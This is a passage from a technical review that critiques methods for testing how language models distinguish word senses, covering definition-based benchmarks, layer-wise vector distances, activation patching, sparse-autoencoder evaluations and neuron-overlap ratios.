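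Meconi and colleagues suggest that models can show abilities in these tasks that they can't show in multiple choice. That is plausible, but the standard is also lower. The expert can accept an explanation of "building" as a structure with walls, whereas in the exam the model must reject three neighbouring definitions. The rise from 82% to 96% therefore reflects both the more natural task and the more lenient standard.

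One comparison between the two models also depends on very few items. Meconi and colleagues report that GPT-4o's explanations beat Llama's by 14 points on the questions from 42 subject areas. All the percentages for that sample are multiples of 1/37, so it apparently had 37 items, which makes the 14-point gap a difference of five items.

Judging definitions by hand is slow. Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *SemBench*, replaced the expert with a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a sentence into a vector. Their method needs only a dictionary with definitions, which makes it attractive for languages without labelled sentences. In its main version, each test item has four steps:

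1. The program picks one sense of an ambiguous word and shows the language model its definition.
2. The model writes a sentence that uses the word in this sense.
3. The model writes a new definition of the word based on that sentence.
4. The encoder checks whether the new definition is closer to the original one or to a distractor, the definition of another sense of the same word.

If **d′** is the vector of the new definition, **d** that of the original and **r** that of the distractor, the model passes when

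$$\mathbf{d}'\cdot\mathbf{d} > \mathbf{d}'\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

so guessing would score 50%. A second version starts from a dictionary's own example sentence and skips the first two steps.

Zubillaga and colleagues ranked twelve open models this way and compared the ranking with their ranking on Word-in-Context (WiC) datasets. The rank correlation for the main version was 0.930 in English, 0.765 in Spanish and 0.657 in Basque, where most models scored close to chance on WiC. About 250 items were enough for a stable ranking in English.

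The two tests behind these correlations share a method. To get the WiC scores, Zubillaga and colleagues had each model define the target word in both sentences, then compared the two definitions with the encoder used for SemBench. A cosine above 0.5 counted as "same meaning". Both tests therefore measure how well a model writes definitions that this encoder can tell apart, and a model whose style suits the encoder would rank higher in both. Comparing SemBench with direct answers to WiC questions would show whether the rankings still agree without the shared method.

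The encoder's own mistakes also enter the score. Suppose a model describes the right sense 95% of the time and the distractor's sense otherwise, and the encoder judges 95% of comparisons correctly. The model's expected score is then

$$0.95\times 0.95+0.05\times 0.05=0.905$$

Zubillaga and colleagues acknowledge that their single encoder may miss subtle distinctions. This especially complicates their difficulty levels, because they used the encoder to choose the distractors. The hard items are those whose two definitions the encoder rates as most similar. Qwen3 32B scored 91.3% on the hard items and 96.9% on the easy ones, but encoder errors may account for some of that difference. Giving the encoder definitions of the same senses from a second dictionary would show how high a perfect model could score.

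Another weakness of the main version is that the model can pass by copying words from step to step. If the original definition of "building" mentions a roof and walls, the model can mention them in its sentence and then repeat them in the new definition. The version that starts from the dictionary's examples avoids this, but it requires a dictionary that has examples.

### What an answer can show about the vectors

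A correct answer is evidence that a model can use information about a word's meaning, but it doesn't show where in the model that information is or whether the vectors for the word's senses are far apart. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about this whole group of tests.

One reason for this is that the prompts Meconi and colleagues used put the definitions after the sentence. When a decoder-only model processes the definition about a roof and walls, it can compare those words directly with everything in the sentence, including "cracking" and "above my head". It may find the best match this way even if its vector for "building" is much the same in every sense. The list of senses that Zhou and colleagues added to their sentence pairs allows the same shortcut.

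In a 2024 experiment that Navigli describes, researchers replaced the ambiguous word with a made-up one but kept the original definitions as options. GPT-4 still chose the right definition about 56% of the time, compared with about 70% on ordinary multiple-choice questions, while smaller models fell below 40%, barely above chance. Navigli interprets the drop as a sign that models rely on what they have already learned about a word. But GPT-4 could answer many questions without seeing the word, as BERT could on WiC, so those answers are not evidence about its vector for that word.

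A model may choose the wrong definition even if its vectors separate the senses. It may have favored an option listed earlier, or it may encode the difference but not use it when answering. Researchers who measured both answers and vector distances have found that the two don't always match.

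## Where in the network senses are separated, and by what measure

A benchmark that compares vectors has to take them from a particular layer, and Duan and colleagues used the last layer for their odd-one-out questions. But the vectors for two senses may be close together in one layer and far apart in another. Scott and colleagues followed ambiguous words through every layer of three decoder-only models: GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers).

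The items are pairs of sentences that share a word. In the homonym pairs, the word's two meanings are supposed to be unrelated, as in "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In the other pairs, a newer meaning grew out of an older one, as with the two kinds of "mouse". Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. Depending on the model, they kept 156 to 167 of the 190 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 of the 97 pairs with related meanings. Results were similar for the two groups, but this is weak evidence about homonymy and polysemy because the homonym list includes words such as "head" and "hand", whose meanings are related.

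### Pairs with different predictions

Scott and colleagues kept a pair only if the model's next-word predictions in the two contexts differed by at least a set amount. The results therefore can't show how often a model fails to tell two senses apart. The selection also guarantees some difference in the final predictions, but it doesn't determine how large that difference is or how it develops from layer to layer.

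The check may not have tested whether the models distinguish senses of the ambiguous word. All three models passed it on "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". These sentences are identical up to and including "pen", so the vector and the prediction at that word must be the same in both. The check must have compared later predictions, presumably at the end of the sentence. Those would differ because the last words differ, even if the model did not distinguish the two senses of "pen".

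### Three measures at every layer

The simplest measure is the cosine distance between the word's two vectors after a given layer. The other two measures use the logit lens, a technique that treats that layer as if it were the model's last. It multiplies the vector by the model's output matrix, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Scott and colleagues took the cosine distance between the two lists of scores. They then converted the lists into next-word probabilities *P* and *Q* and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

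$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

This is 0 when the two predictions are identical, and large when *P* favours words that *Q* makes very unlikely. Because some divergences for Llama were infinite, the researchers ranked the values for Llama and Qwen from 0 to 1 instead of averaging them. These are the results for homonyms:

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
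|---|---|---|---|
| **Cosine distance between vectors** | | | |
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| **Divergence between predictions** | | | |
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the two uses are furthest apart in the middle layers and move partly back together in the late ones, where the predictions differ most. In their discussion, Scott and colleagues describe the late separation as the smallest, but their figures contradict this. In GPT-2 the late distance is more than twice the early one, and in Qwen it rises again to 0.50 in the last layer. They also chose the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at the curves, which makes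 a peak in the middle group easier to find.

The partial return also depends on the measure. In GPT-2, the distance between the lists of scores grew with depth. For pairs with related meanings, it rose from 0.101 to 0.290 and then 0.410, while the distance between the vectors themselves fell from 0.188 in the middle layers to 0.153 in the late ones. The output matrix weights some directions more than others, so two vectors can become more alike overall but less alike in the directions that affect the next word.

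The contrast may also arise because KL divergence, unlike cosine, depends on the size of the scores. Suppose a two-word vocabulary has scores of (2, 1) in one context and (1, 2) in the other. The cosine is 0.8 and the divergence is about 0.46. If every score is ten times larger, the cosine is still 0.8 but the divergence is about 10. Vectors in these models usually grow longer with depth, and the models rescale them before the output step. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying by the output matrix but don't mention this rescaling. If they left it out, longer vectors alone would increase the divergence in late layers. The infinite values hint at this, since they arose when nearly all the probability fell on one word, and few words in ordinary text leave only one plausible continuation.

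### The word-order control

Two uses of a word may have different vectors because its position or grammatical role differs. To check this, Scott and colleagues took words that keep their sense when a sentence is reordered, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and measured the distance between their vectors in Llama. The last row of the table below subtracts one median from the other, so it is only a rough guide.

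| Median cosine distance in Llama-3.2-3B | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonym in two senses | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Same word in reordered sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |
| Difference | 0.370 | 0.323 | 0.292 |

The homonym distances are larger than those of the control words in every layer, so word order alone can't explain them. But the control words, whose sense never changes, are also furthest apart in the middle layers and partly converge in the late ones. Subtracting their distance from the homonym distance removes the middle peak and leaves a difference that shrinks steadily from the early layers to the late ones. The rise and fall in Llama may therefore have little to do with word sense.

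The control also doesn't account for differences in topic or part of speech. Both "cat" sentences contain the same words, whereas the two "bank" sentences are about different topics. "Cat" is a noun both times, while many of the homonym pairs contrast a noun with a verb, as in "Please read my book now" and "Would you please book my reservation". A better control would use two sentences on different topics in which "bank" means the riverside both times. Without it, a distance of 0.55 can't show that the model has separated two senses, because two uses with the same sense might be just as far apart.

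### How cosine can mislead

Cosine similarity has two known weaknesses here. Vectors crowd into a narrow cone, which is called anisotropy, and a few dimensions with very large values influence the result. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel named these "rogue dimensions" in 2021.

A small example shows both effects. Each vector below has three numbers. The first two encode the sense of "bank", and the third encodes something irrelevant, such as the style of the text.

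| Use of "bank" | Only the sense | Crowded | One dominant dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: financial | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 1, 5) |
| *b*: financial | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 1, 1) |
| *x*: riverside | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0, 5) |
| Cosine of *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Cosine of *a* and *x* | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the crowded case, all three vectors have the same large third number. The two financial uses are still the closest pair, so a test that picks the nearest option gives the right answer, but the riverside use now looks almost identical to them. In the last column, the third number varies, and *a* is closer to the riverside use than to the other financial one. Cosine now gives the wrong answer, although the sense information is intact and a classifier using only the first number would sort all three uses correctly.

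Subtracting the average vector before taking the cosine would remove the crowding, since the shared 5 would disappear. It wouldn't fix the last column, where the third number differs between uses. Rescaling each dimension to have the same spread would help with that, but it could also amplify dimensions that contain only noise.

Scott and colleagues report cosines without adjusting for crowding. They argue that this makes their result conservative, because they found the two uses furthest apart in the middle layers, where earlier work found the vectors of decoder-only models to be most crowded. The argument is reasonable for the middle peak, but it relies on other researchers' measurements on other text. They could have measured the crowding themselves by computing the cosine between random words in their own sentences at each layer.

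### Copying a vector into another sentence

Activation patching tests whether a vector affects the model's output, so it avoids the problems with cosine. One of the pairs consists of "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the river sentence and save the vector at "bank" after a chosen layer.
2. Run it on the money sentence up to the same layer, then replace its vector at "bank" with the saved one.
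3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the next-word predictions.
4. Count how many of the ten most likely words are also among the top ten for the unaltered river sentence.

The researchers repeated this for every layer and in both directions. The word has to be in the same position in both sentences, which left only 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 pairs with related meanings. They also required that fewer than 40% of the top predictions be the same to begin with. The table gives the share of the top ten that matched the sentence the vector came from, with a range where the two directions differed:

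| Homonyms | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

Scott and colleagues take the late-layer scores as causal evidence that the vectors still carry the sense distinction even though they have moved closer together. This is correct, but the models' design almost guarantees such scores. After the last layer, a model computes its prediction at a word from that word's vector alone, so copying the whole vector also copies the prediction. When the vector is copied a few layers earlier, the remaining layers have little opportunity to change that result.

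The middle-layer scores are more informative because the many later layers can still use "The local" in the money sentence. Even so, about two thirds to three quarters of the top predictions come from the river sentence. So by the middle of the network, the vector at "bank" already contains most of what determines the next word.

Patching may change the prediction for reasons other than the word's sense, because it moves the whole vector, including information about grammar, topic and style, and any of these can affect the next word. One pair in the pool contrasts "They decided to hide" with "The armor is hide", where the difference between a verb and a noun would be enough to change the prediction. A useful control would copy vectors between two sentences that use the word in the same sense. If the predictions changed just as much, the effect wouldn't be specific to sense. Moving only the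 directions that distinguish the senses would be a more precise test.

In a last experiment, Scott and colleagues set one layer's vectors to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts remained in later layers. In Llama, the cosine distances fell by at most about 14%, while the difference in predictions fell by at least 95%, another case where the two measures gave different results. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer eliminated almost all of the difference on both measures. But models don't normally process anything like an all-zero vector, so some of the loss may come from general damage and not from removing information about the word.

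### A classifier that does worst in the middle

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found almost the opposite pattern. They took words with sense labels from SemCor and trained a linear classifier on the vectors from each layer of Google's Gemma-12B. The classifier had to choose among the 1,000 most frequent senses in the training text. Its accuracy fell between the early and intermediate layers, then partly recovered in the second half of the network.

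The design of the classifier could explain this. The 1,000 senses belong to many different words, so most of the task is working out which word the vector represents. Suppose the classifier identifies the word with probability *q* and then chooses among its senses correctly with probability *s*, so that its accuracy is roughly *qs*. With invented figures:

| | Identifies the word (*q*) | Then chooses the sense (*s*) | Accuracy (*qs*) |
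|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Middle layer | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Accuracy falls even though the middle layer separates the senses better. Something similar could plausibly happen in Gemma, because Rizwan and colleagues also trained classifiers to recover the input word from its vector, and these were least accurate at roughly the same depth and partly recovered in later layers. Accuracy on senses may therefore mostly follow accuracy on word identity. Training a separate classifier for each word would remove this effect, since each classifier would only have to distinguish the senses of one word, such as "bank".

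Using a classifier instead of cosine doesn't fully explain the conflict. In another test, Rizwan and colleagues compared whole sentences by Euclidean distance after scaling their vectors to length 1, which gives the same ranking as cosine. Each item had a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that reused most of the wording. For example, one sentence says that a motorcycle is parked inside a building, and its distractor says that it is parked outside. The model passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. When the researchers averaged the vectors of all the words, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers. The models included Llama 3.2, and in that family Scott and colleagues found the two uses of a word furthest apart in the middle layers.

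These results are compatible, since the middle layers can separate two uses of "bank" and still place sentences with similar wording close together. But the results show that no layer is best for meaning in general.

In *CALE*, Liétard and Loiseau (2025) used SemCor to test whether XLM-R, a 24-layer bidirectional model, could identify when two words in context expressed the same concept. They scored the model with a cosine threshold, and chance on this task is 50%.

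| Layers averaged | Same word in both sentences | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| 14 to 17 | 59.1 | 68.4 |
| 21 to 24 | 59.6 | 63.5 |

The last layers did as well as the upper-middle layers on two uses of the same word, but about five points worse on different words. The corpus, model and measure are the same in both columns, so the change in which layers look best comes from the question alone. The table skips layers 5 to 13, which include much of the depth where Rizwan and colleagues found the lowest performance in Gemma, so it doesn't rule out a similar dip here.

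### Comparing uses within and across senses

The homonym distances lacked a same-sense comparison. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) included one in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*. They had language models write ten sentences for each meaning of homonyms with two meanings, then extracted each homonym's vectors from every layer of 21 models.

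Their disambiguation score, or D-score, converts each cosine into an angle and subtracts it from 90 degrees, so that a higher value means greater similarity. For a given layer, let *S* be the average similarity of a word's uses and *B* the average similarity of random words from the same sentences:

$$D=(S_{\text{same}}-B_{\text{same}})-(S_{\text{cross}}-B_{\text{cross}})$$

"Same" means uses that share a sense, and "cross" means uses with different senses. If same-sense uses are 30 degrees apart on average and different-sense uses are 50 degrees apart, the similarities are 60 and 40. Subtracting a baseline of 15 from each leaves 45 and 25, so *D* is 20.

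The baselines are meant to correct for crowding, but they cancel whenever they are equal, as in this example. Crowding also shrinks the angles between uses, which the baselines can't undo. In the three-number example above, the angle between the financial and riverside uses is 90 degrees without crowding and about 16 degrees with it. Crowded layers will therefore tend to have lower D-scores even if they contain the same information about sense as less crowded ones.

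A ratio avoids this problem. The toolkit that Marques and colleagues describe uses the silhouette coefficient. If *a* is a use's average distance to others in its own group and *b* is its average distance to the other group, the coefficient is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If a use of a word has a mean distance of *a* = 0.2 to other uses in its own group and *b* = 0.5 to uses in the nearest other group, its silhouette score is 0.6. The score stays the same if crowding halves both distances. The toolkit groups uses by the subject of the Wikipedia article they come from, so "current" in physics and "current" in economics are in separate groups. It would therefore give a high score to a model that separated only the topics.

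The layer with the highest D-score varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Best layer, English | D-score | Best layer, Chinese | D-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 12 of 24 | 25.3 | 15 of 24 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 of 12 | 9.6 | 6 of 12 | 1.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 15.8 | 29 of 48 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 28 | 16.9 | 23 of 28 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 32 | 16.9 | 24 of 32 | 6.7 |
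| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 14.0 | 10 of 28 | 6.9 |

Scott and colleagues also studied two of these models. The two studies roughly agree on GPT-2 Small, since layer 9 is at the border between Scott and colleagues' middle and late groups, but they disagree on Llama-3.2-3B. Its D-score peaks a fifth of the way through the network, among the layers Scott and colleagues count as early, and then falls in the middle, where their raw distances are largest. Both studies start from cosines, so the disagreement most likely comes from the same-sense comparison and the choice of words. A 2024 study of Llama 2 that Marques and colleagues summarise also points to an early peak. It used Word-in-Context pairs, corrected for anisotropy, and found the best results around layers 6 to 8 of 32.

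The best layer also depends on the material. For Llama-3.2-3B, it is layer 6 in English and layer 23 in Chinese. This gap may exaggerate the difference between the languages, because the Chinese scores hardly change over the middle and late layers, so a small fluctuation can determine which layer scores highest.

Ma and colleagues also found that nearly all the models separated homonyms better when the two meanings were different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the verb. (They state the reverse in their conclusion, but their results clearly show this advantage.) In English, the advantage usually peaked in an earlier layer than the overall score did. Many of the homonym pairs used by Scott and colleagues combine a noun with a verb, so grammar probably accounts for part of the distance they found in early layers.

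In 2024, Pamela Rivière, Anne Beatty-Martínez and Sean Trott used human judgments as the standard instead of sense labels. They wrote sentences for ambiguous Spanish nouns, asked people how related the uses were, and compared the ratings with cosine distances from every layer of several BERT-type models. They report that how the distances changed from layer to layer depended on the model's design and size. In *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024) found that even within one BERT model, the layer-by-layer pattern changes with the position of the word and the length of the sentence.

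The measure, the model and the material can therefore each change where separation peaks. The measure is the most likely explanation for the conflict between Gemma and the models that Scott and colleagues studied, because Scott and colleagues report raw distances without a same-sense comparison, while the Gemma classifier has to identify the word as well as the sense. To confirm this, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same sentences in the same model. Scott and colleagues leave classifiers for future work.

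### When a model's ratings disagree with its vectors

In another 2024 study, Luca Capone and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to rate how similar the uses of ambiguous words were. According to Scott and colleagues' summary, the ratings correlated moderately with human ratings but only weakly with the similarities between the models' vectors.

Scott and colleagues suggest that their findings explain this gap. If the two uses move closer together in late layers while the predictions keep diverging, late-layer similarities will not reflect distinctions that affect those predictions. If this explanation is right, vectors from the middle layers should match a model's ratings better than vectors from the last layer, which researchers could check.

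But other explanations would produce the same gap. A model that rates two uses can read both sentences in full before it answers, whereas the vector at "bank" contains no information from the words after it. Dominant dimensions could also distort the cosines in every layer. The ratings themselves may be noisy, and the three models that Scott and colleagues analysed were base models, which are not trained to answer such requests.

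### Choosing a layer

A model that scores low in its last layer may still separate the senses in an earlier one. Testing only the last layer also makes comparisons between models unreliable. On English homonyms, GPT-2 XL reaches its best D-score in its last layer, while Llama-3.1-8B reaches its best in layer 6 of 32. A last-layer test would compare GPT-2 XL at its best layer with Llama-3.1-8B far past its best layer, so the ranking could reflect where in each network the senses are separated rather than how well.

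Reporting each model's best layer is fairer but introduces its own upward bias. On a test with 300 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. If 32 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would exceed their true accuracy by about six points on average, by chance. Neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers. Choosing the layer on one set of words and reporting the score on another avoids this bias.

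Publishing the whole curve would be better still, provided it includes same-sense pairs and, at each layer, results from a classifier trained separately for each word, which can detect sense information that cosine misses. If cosine and the classifiers both did badly at one layer and well at the next, the model had probably not yet computed the sense at the earlier layer, or had stored it at another word in the sentence.

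## Shared word or shared meaning: tests on neurons and sparse autoencoders

The studies of hidden layers compared whole vectors. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its parts, also want to know what each part responds to. The part they usually study is a neuron, which is one number in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer. Suppose a neuron is active at "bank" in a sentence about loans and again in a sentence about a river. It may respond to two unrelated concepts, finance and rivers, or it may simply detect the word "bank".

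### Polysemy and polysemanticity

Polysemanticity, unlike polysemy, is a property of neurons rather than words. A polysemantic neuron responds to a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one kind of input.

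The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features of its data than it has neurons. It can do this by representing each feature with its own combination of neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several features. The features stay distinguishable because only a few are present at a time.

Bricken and colleagues use a toy model to show that polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its data contain four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron detects only one feature, the model predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability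 evenly between two words, for a lower loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

If superposition does hide a model's features, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might recover them. The autoencoder approximates a vector **x** from inside the model as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each **d**ᵢ is the direction of one feature, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how active that feature is, and **b** is a constant. This resembles the sparse coding that recovered senses from static vectors, except that a small network computes the weights. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total activity, so most features stay at zero.

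Neither part of this objective measures meaning, so an autoencoder could reconstruct its inputs accurately from few features even if none matched a concept a person would recognise. Ambiguous words offer a direct check of whether features match meanings, because people have already labelled which uses differ in meaning.

### PS-Eval: do two uses share their strongest feature?

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built such a check, PS-Eval, from Word-in-Context pairs in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They kept 1,112 pairs whose target word is a single token in GPT-2 Small, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings. For each use of the word, they run the model's vector through an autoencoder and note the most active feature. The two uses in a pair should share a top feature if they have the same meaning and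 have different top features otherwise.

Here is an invented result for eight pairs with the word "space", which can mean outer space or a gap:

| | Same meaning (4 pairs) | Different meanings (4 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | 3 (true positives, TP) | 2 (false positives, FP) |
| Different top features | 1 (false negative, FN) | 2 (true negatives, TN) |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that get the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that get different ones:

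$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=\frac{3}{4}=0.75,\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}=\frac{2}{4}=0.5$$

When half the pairs are of each kind, accuracy is the average of the two rates, here 62.5%. Precision, the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning, is 3/5. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.67.

Recall and specificity are each easy to maximise alone. If one feature fires most strongly for "space" in every sentence, recall is 1 and specificity is 0. Minegishi and colleagues point out that if the top feature is random, specificity is almost 1 and recall is almost 0. They recommend looking at all the measures together, and suggest accuracy or F1 if a single number is needed.

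Accuracy is a safer choice than F1. Both of these useless autoencoders have 50% accuracy. On F1, the random one scores about 0, but the pure word detector scores 0.67, the same as the autoencoder in the example, which does partly separate the senses.

### What PS-Eval found about autoencoder design

This weakness of F1 affects one of the main findings. Minegishi and colleagues compared three rules for deciding which features count as active. ReLU keeps every positive value, JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold, and TopK keeps the *k* largest. Researchers introduced JumpReLU and TopK to get better reconstructions from fewer active features, but ReLU had the highest F1 on PS-Eval, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. The last column below is calculated from the published F1 and recall.

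| Autoencoder on layer 4 of GPT-2 Small | Recall | F1 | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.903 | 0.762 | 72% |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.667 | 50% |
| TopK, *k* = 384 | 0.620 | 0.655 | 67% |
| TopK, *k* = 192 | 0.754 | 0.617 | 53% |

This JumpReLU autoencoder gave the same top feature to nearly every pair, whatever the meanings, so it did no better than guessing, yet it beat both TopK versions on F1. ReLU's lead over the better TopK version is also uncertain, because a separate table lists only 65.9% accuracy for a default-size ReLU autoencoder on the same layer. The results still support the broader claim that better reconstruction from fewer features doesn't guarantee better separation of senses.

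Increasing the number of features in the autoencoder improved accuracy up to a point. On layer 4, accuracy was 60.1% with eight times as many features as the vector has dimensions, 65.9% with 32 times as many, 66.7% with 64 times and 65.8% with 128 times. The margin of error with 1,112 pairs is nearly three points, so the last three scores are indistinguishable.

The findings on layers and components rely on specificity. Specificity rose from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onward, and Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model works out a word's meaning gradually. But the autoencoders also reconstructed deeper layers less accurately and used more features to do it, and a less stable top feature would raise specificity even if the model distinguished senses no better. The same doubt applies to their comparison of components within layer 4, where the attention output had the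 highest specificity but the lowest F1. This would be expected if its top feature often changed between sentences even when the meaning didn't. Attention must contribute to disambiguation somewhere, since no other component moves information between words, but high specificity alone isn't good evidence of that contribution.

Minegishi and colleagues also tested other researchers' published autoencoders. One for GPT-2 Small had a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.38, so in 62% of the different-meaning pairs the two uses had the same top feature. The autoencoders for Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B were close to chance, with accuracies of 51% and 52%.

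### Is the top feature about meaning?

Minegishi and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the top features represent, listing the tokens that each feature makes more likely. The lists fit two meanings of "space" well. When the word appears in a sentence about astronauts, the list includes "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". When it refers to the space between someone's teeth, the list includes "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

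The lists for "ball" are less convincing. In a sentence about a formal dance, the top tokens are "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine" and "park". Added to "ball", these give "balloons", "ballistics", "balloon", "ballantine" and "ballpark", so the feature seems to predict how a string starting with "ball" might continue and to be unrelated to dancing. Minegishi and colleagues instead connect "park" with a social gathering.

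They acknowledge that the most active feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning. This was quite likely with their default ReLU autoencoder, which had an average of 531 active features for a vector of 768 numbers. If the strongest feature detects the word and the next few encode its sense, PS-Eval will count a different-meaning pair as a failure even though the autoencoder has separated the senses. Comparing all the active features would avoid this error.

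### What a synonym control adds

A same-word test can't show why two uses share a feature. The table below gives five kinds of feature that might be active at the financial "bank", and whether each would be active at both words of a pair:

| What the feature responds to | Same word, same sense | Same word, different senses | Synonyms, such as "bank" and "lender" | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
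| The word "bank" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Bank" only as a financial firm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Financial firms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Financial firms and riversides | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any noun | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

PS-Eval uses only the first two kinds of pair, so it can't distinguish a feature that detects the word "bank" from one that mixes finance with rivers or one that responds to all nouns. It also can't show whether a feature that passes represents a concept or just one use of one word. Tests with synonyms and unrelated words distinguish these cases.

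In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa use all four kinds of pair. They chose 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor and two clearly different senses of each, with at least five sentences per sense and about ten on average. They left out verbs such as "get" and "make", whose senses often differ more in grammar than in meaning. The synonym comparison covers only the 251 words that had a synonym with enough sentences in SemCor.

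For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the neurons at the target word in every layer, then measured the overlap between two sentences by cosine similarity. Let *S* be the average overlap for the same word in the same sense, *P* for the same word in different senses, *Y* for synonyms and *U* for unrelated words. Their lexical-identity ratio is

$$R=\frac{P-Y}{S-U}$$

It is positive when sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning, 0 when both produce the same amount, and 1 when the word accounts for all the overlap.

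The values in between are easy to misread. Write *f* for the overlap that a shared word adds (*P* − *U*) and *m* for the overlap that a shared meaning adds (*Y* − *U*). If the two effects simply add up, then *S* − *U* = *f* + *m*, and

$$R=\frac{f-m}{f+m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{f}{f+m}=\frac{1+R}{2}$$

A ratio of 0.45 therefore means that the shared word accounts for about 73% of the added overlap, not 45%.

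### The word counts for more than the meaning

In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two senses of one word overlapped more than two synonyms did. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest, the average overlap across layers was 0.117 for different senses and 0.076 for synonyms, with a ratio of 0.45. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same order in GPT-2, BERT and Pythia-1B, using Wikipedia sentences for the 20 nouns of CoarseWSD-20.

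The ratio falls from the early layers to the later ones, though not steadily:

| Model | Input embeddings | First layer | Lowest in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| BERT-base | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |

The first column comes from the static vectors that enter the model. In the decoder-only models, the ratio is higher in the first layer than in these vectors, so Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models don't merely inherit the effect from their input. But the increase is small in most of them, and the ratio is well below its starting value in the later layers listed. The simpler reading is that the word's identity dominates at the input and the network gradually adds information about meaning.

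One-way attention in the seven decoder-only models may also explain part of the result, since it raises the overlap between different senses when the clue comes after the word. It can't be the whole explanation, because BERT and ELECTRA use the whole sentence and show the same order.

The comparison probably understates how much the models represent shared meaning, because three things would lower the overlap between synonyms. When a word consists of several tokens, the activations come from its last token, which may be a fragment with little meaning by itself. Few synonyms are fully interchangeable. And in a decoder-only model, the vector at a word helps to predict the next token, which depends on the particular word as well as on its meaning ("bank" often precedes "account", but "lender" doesn't).

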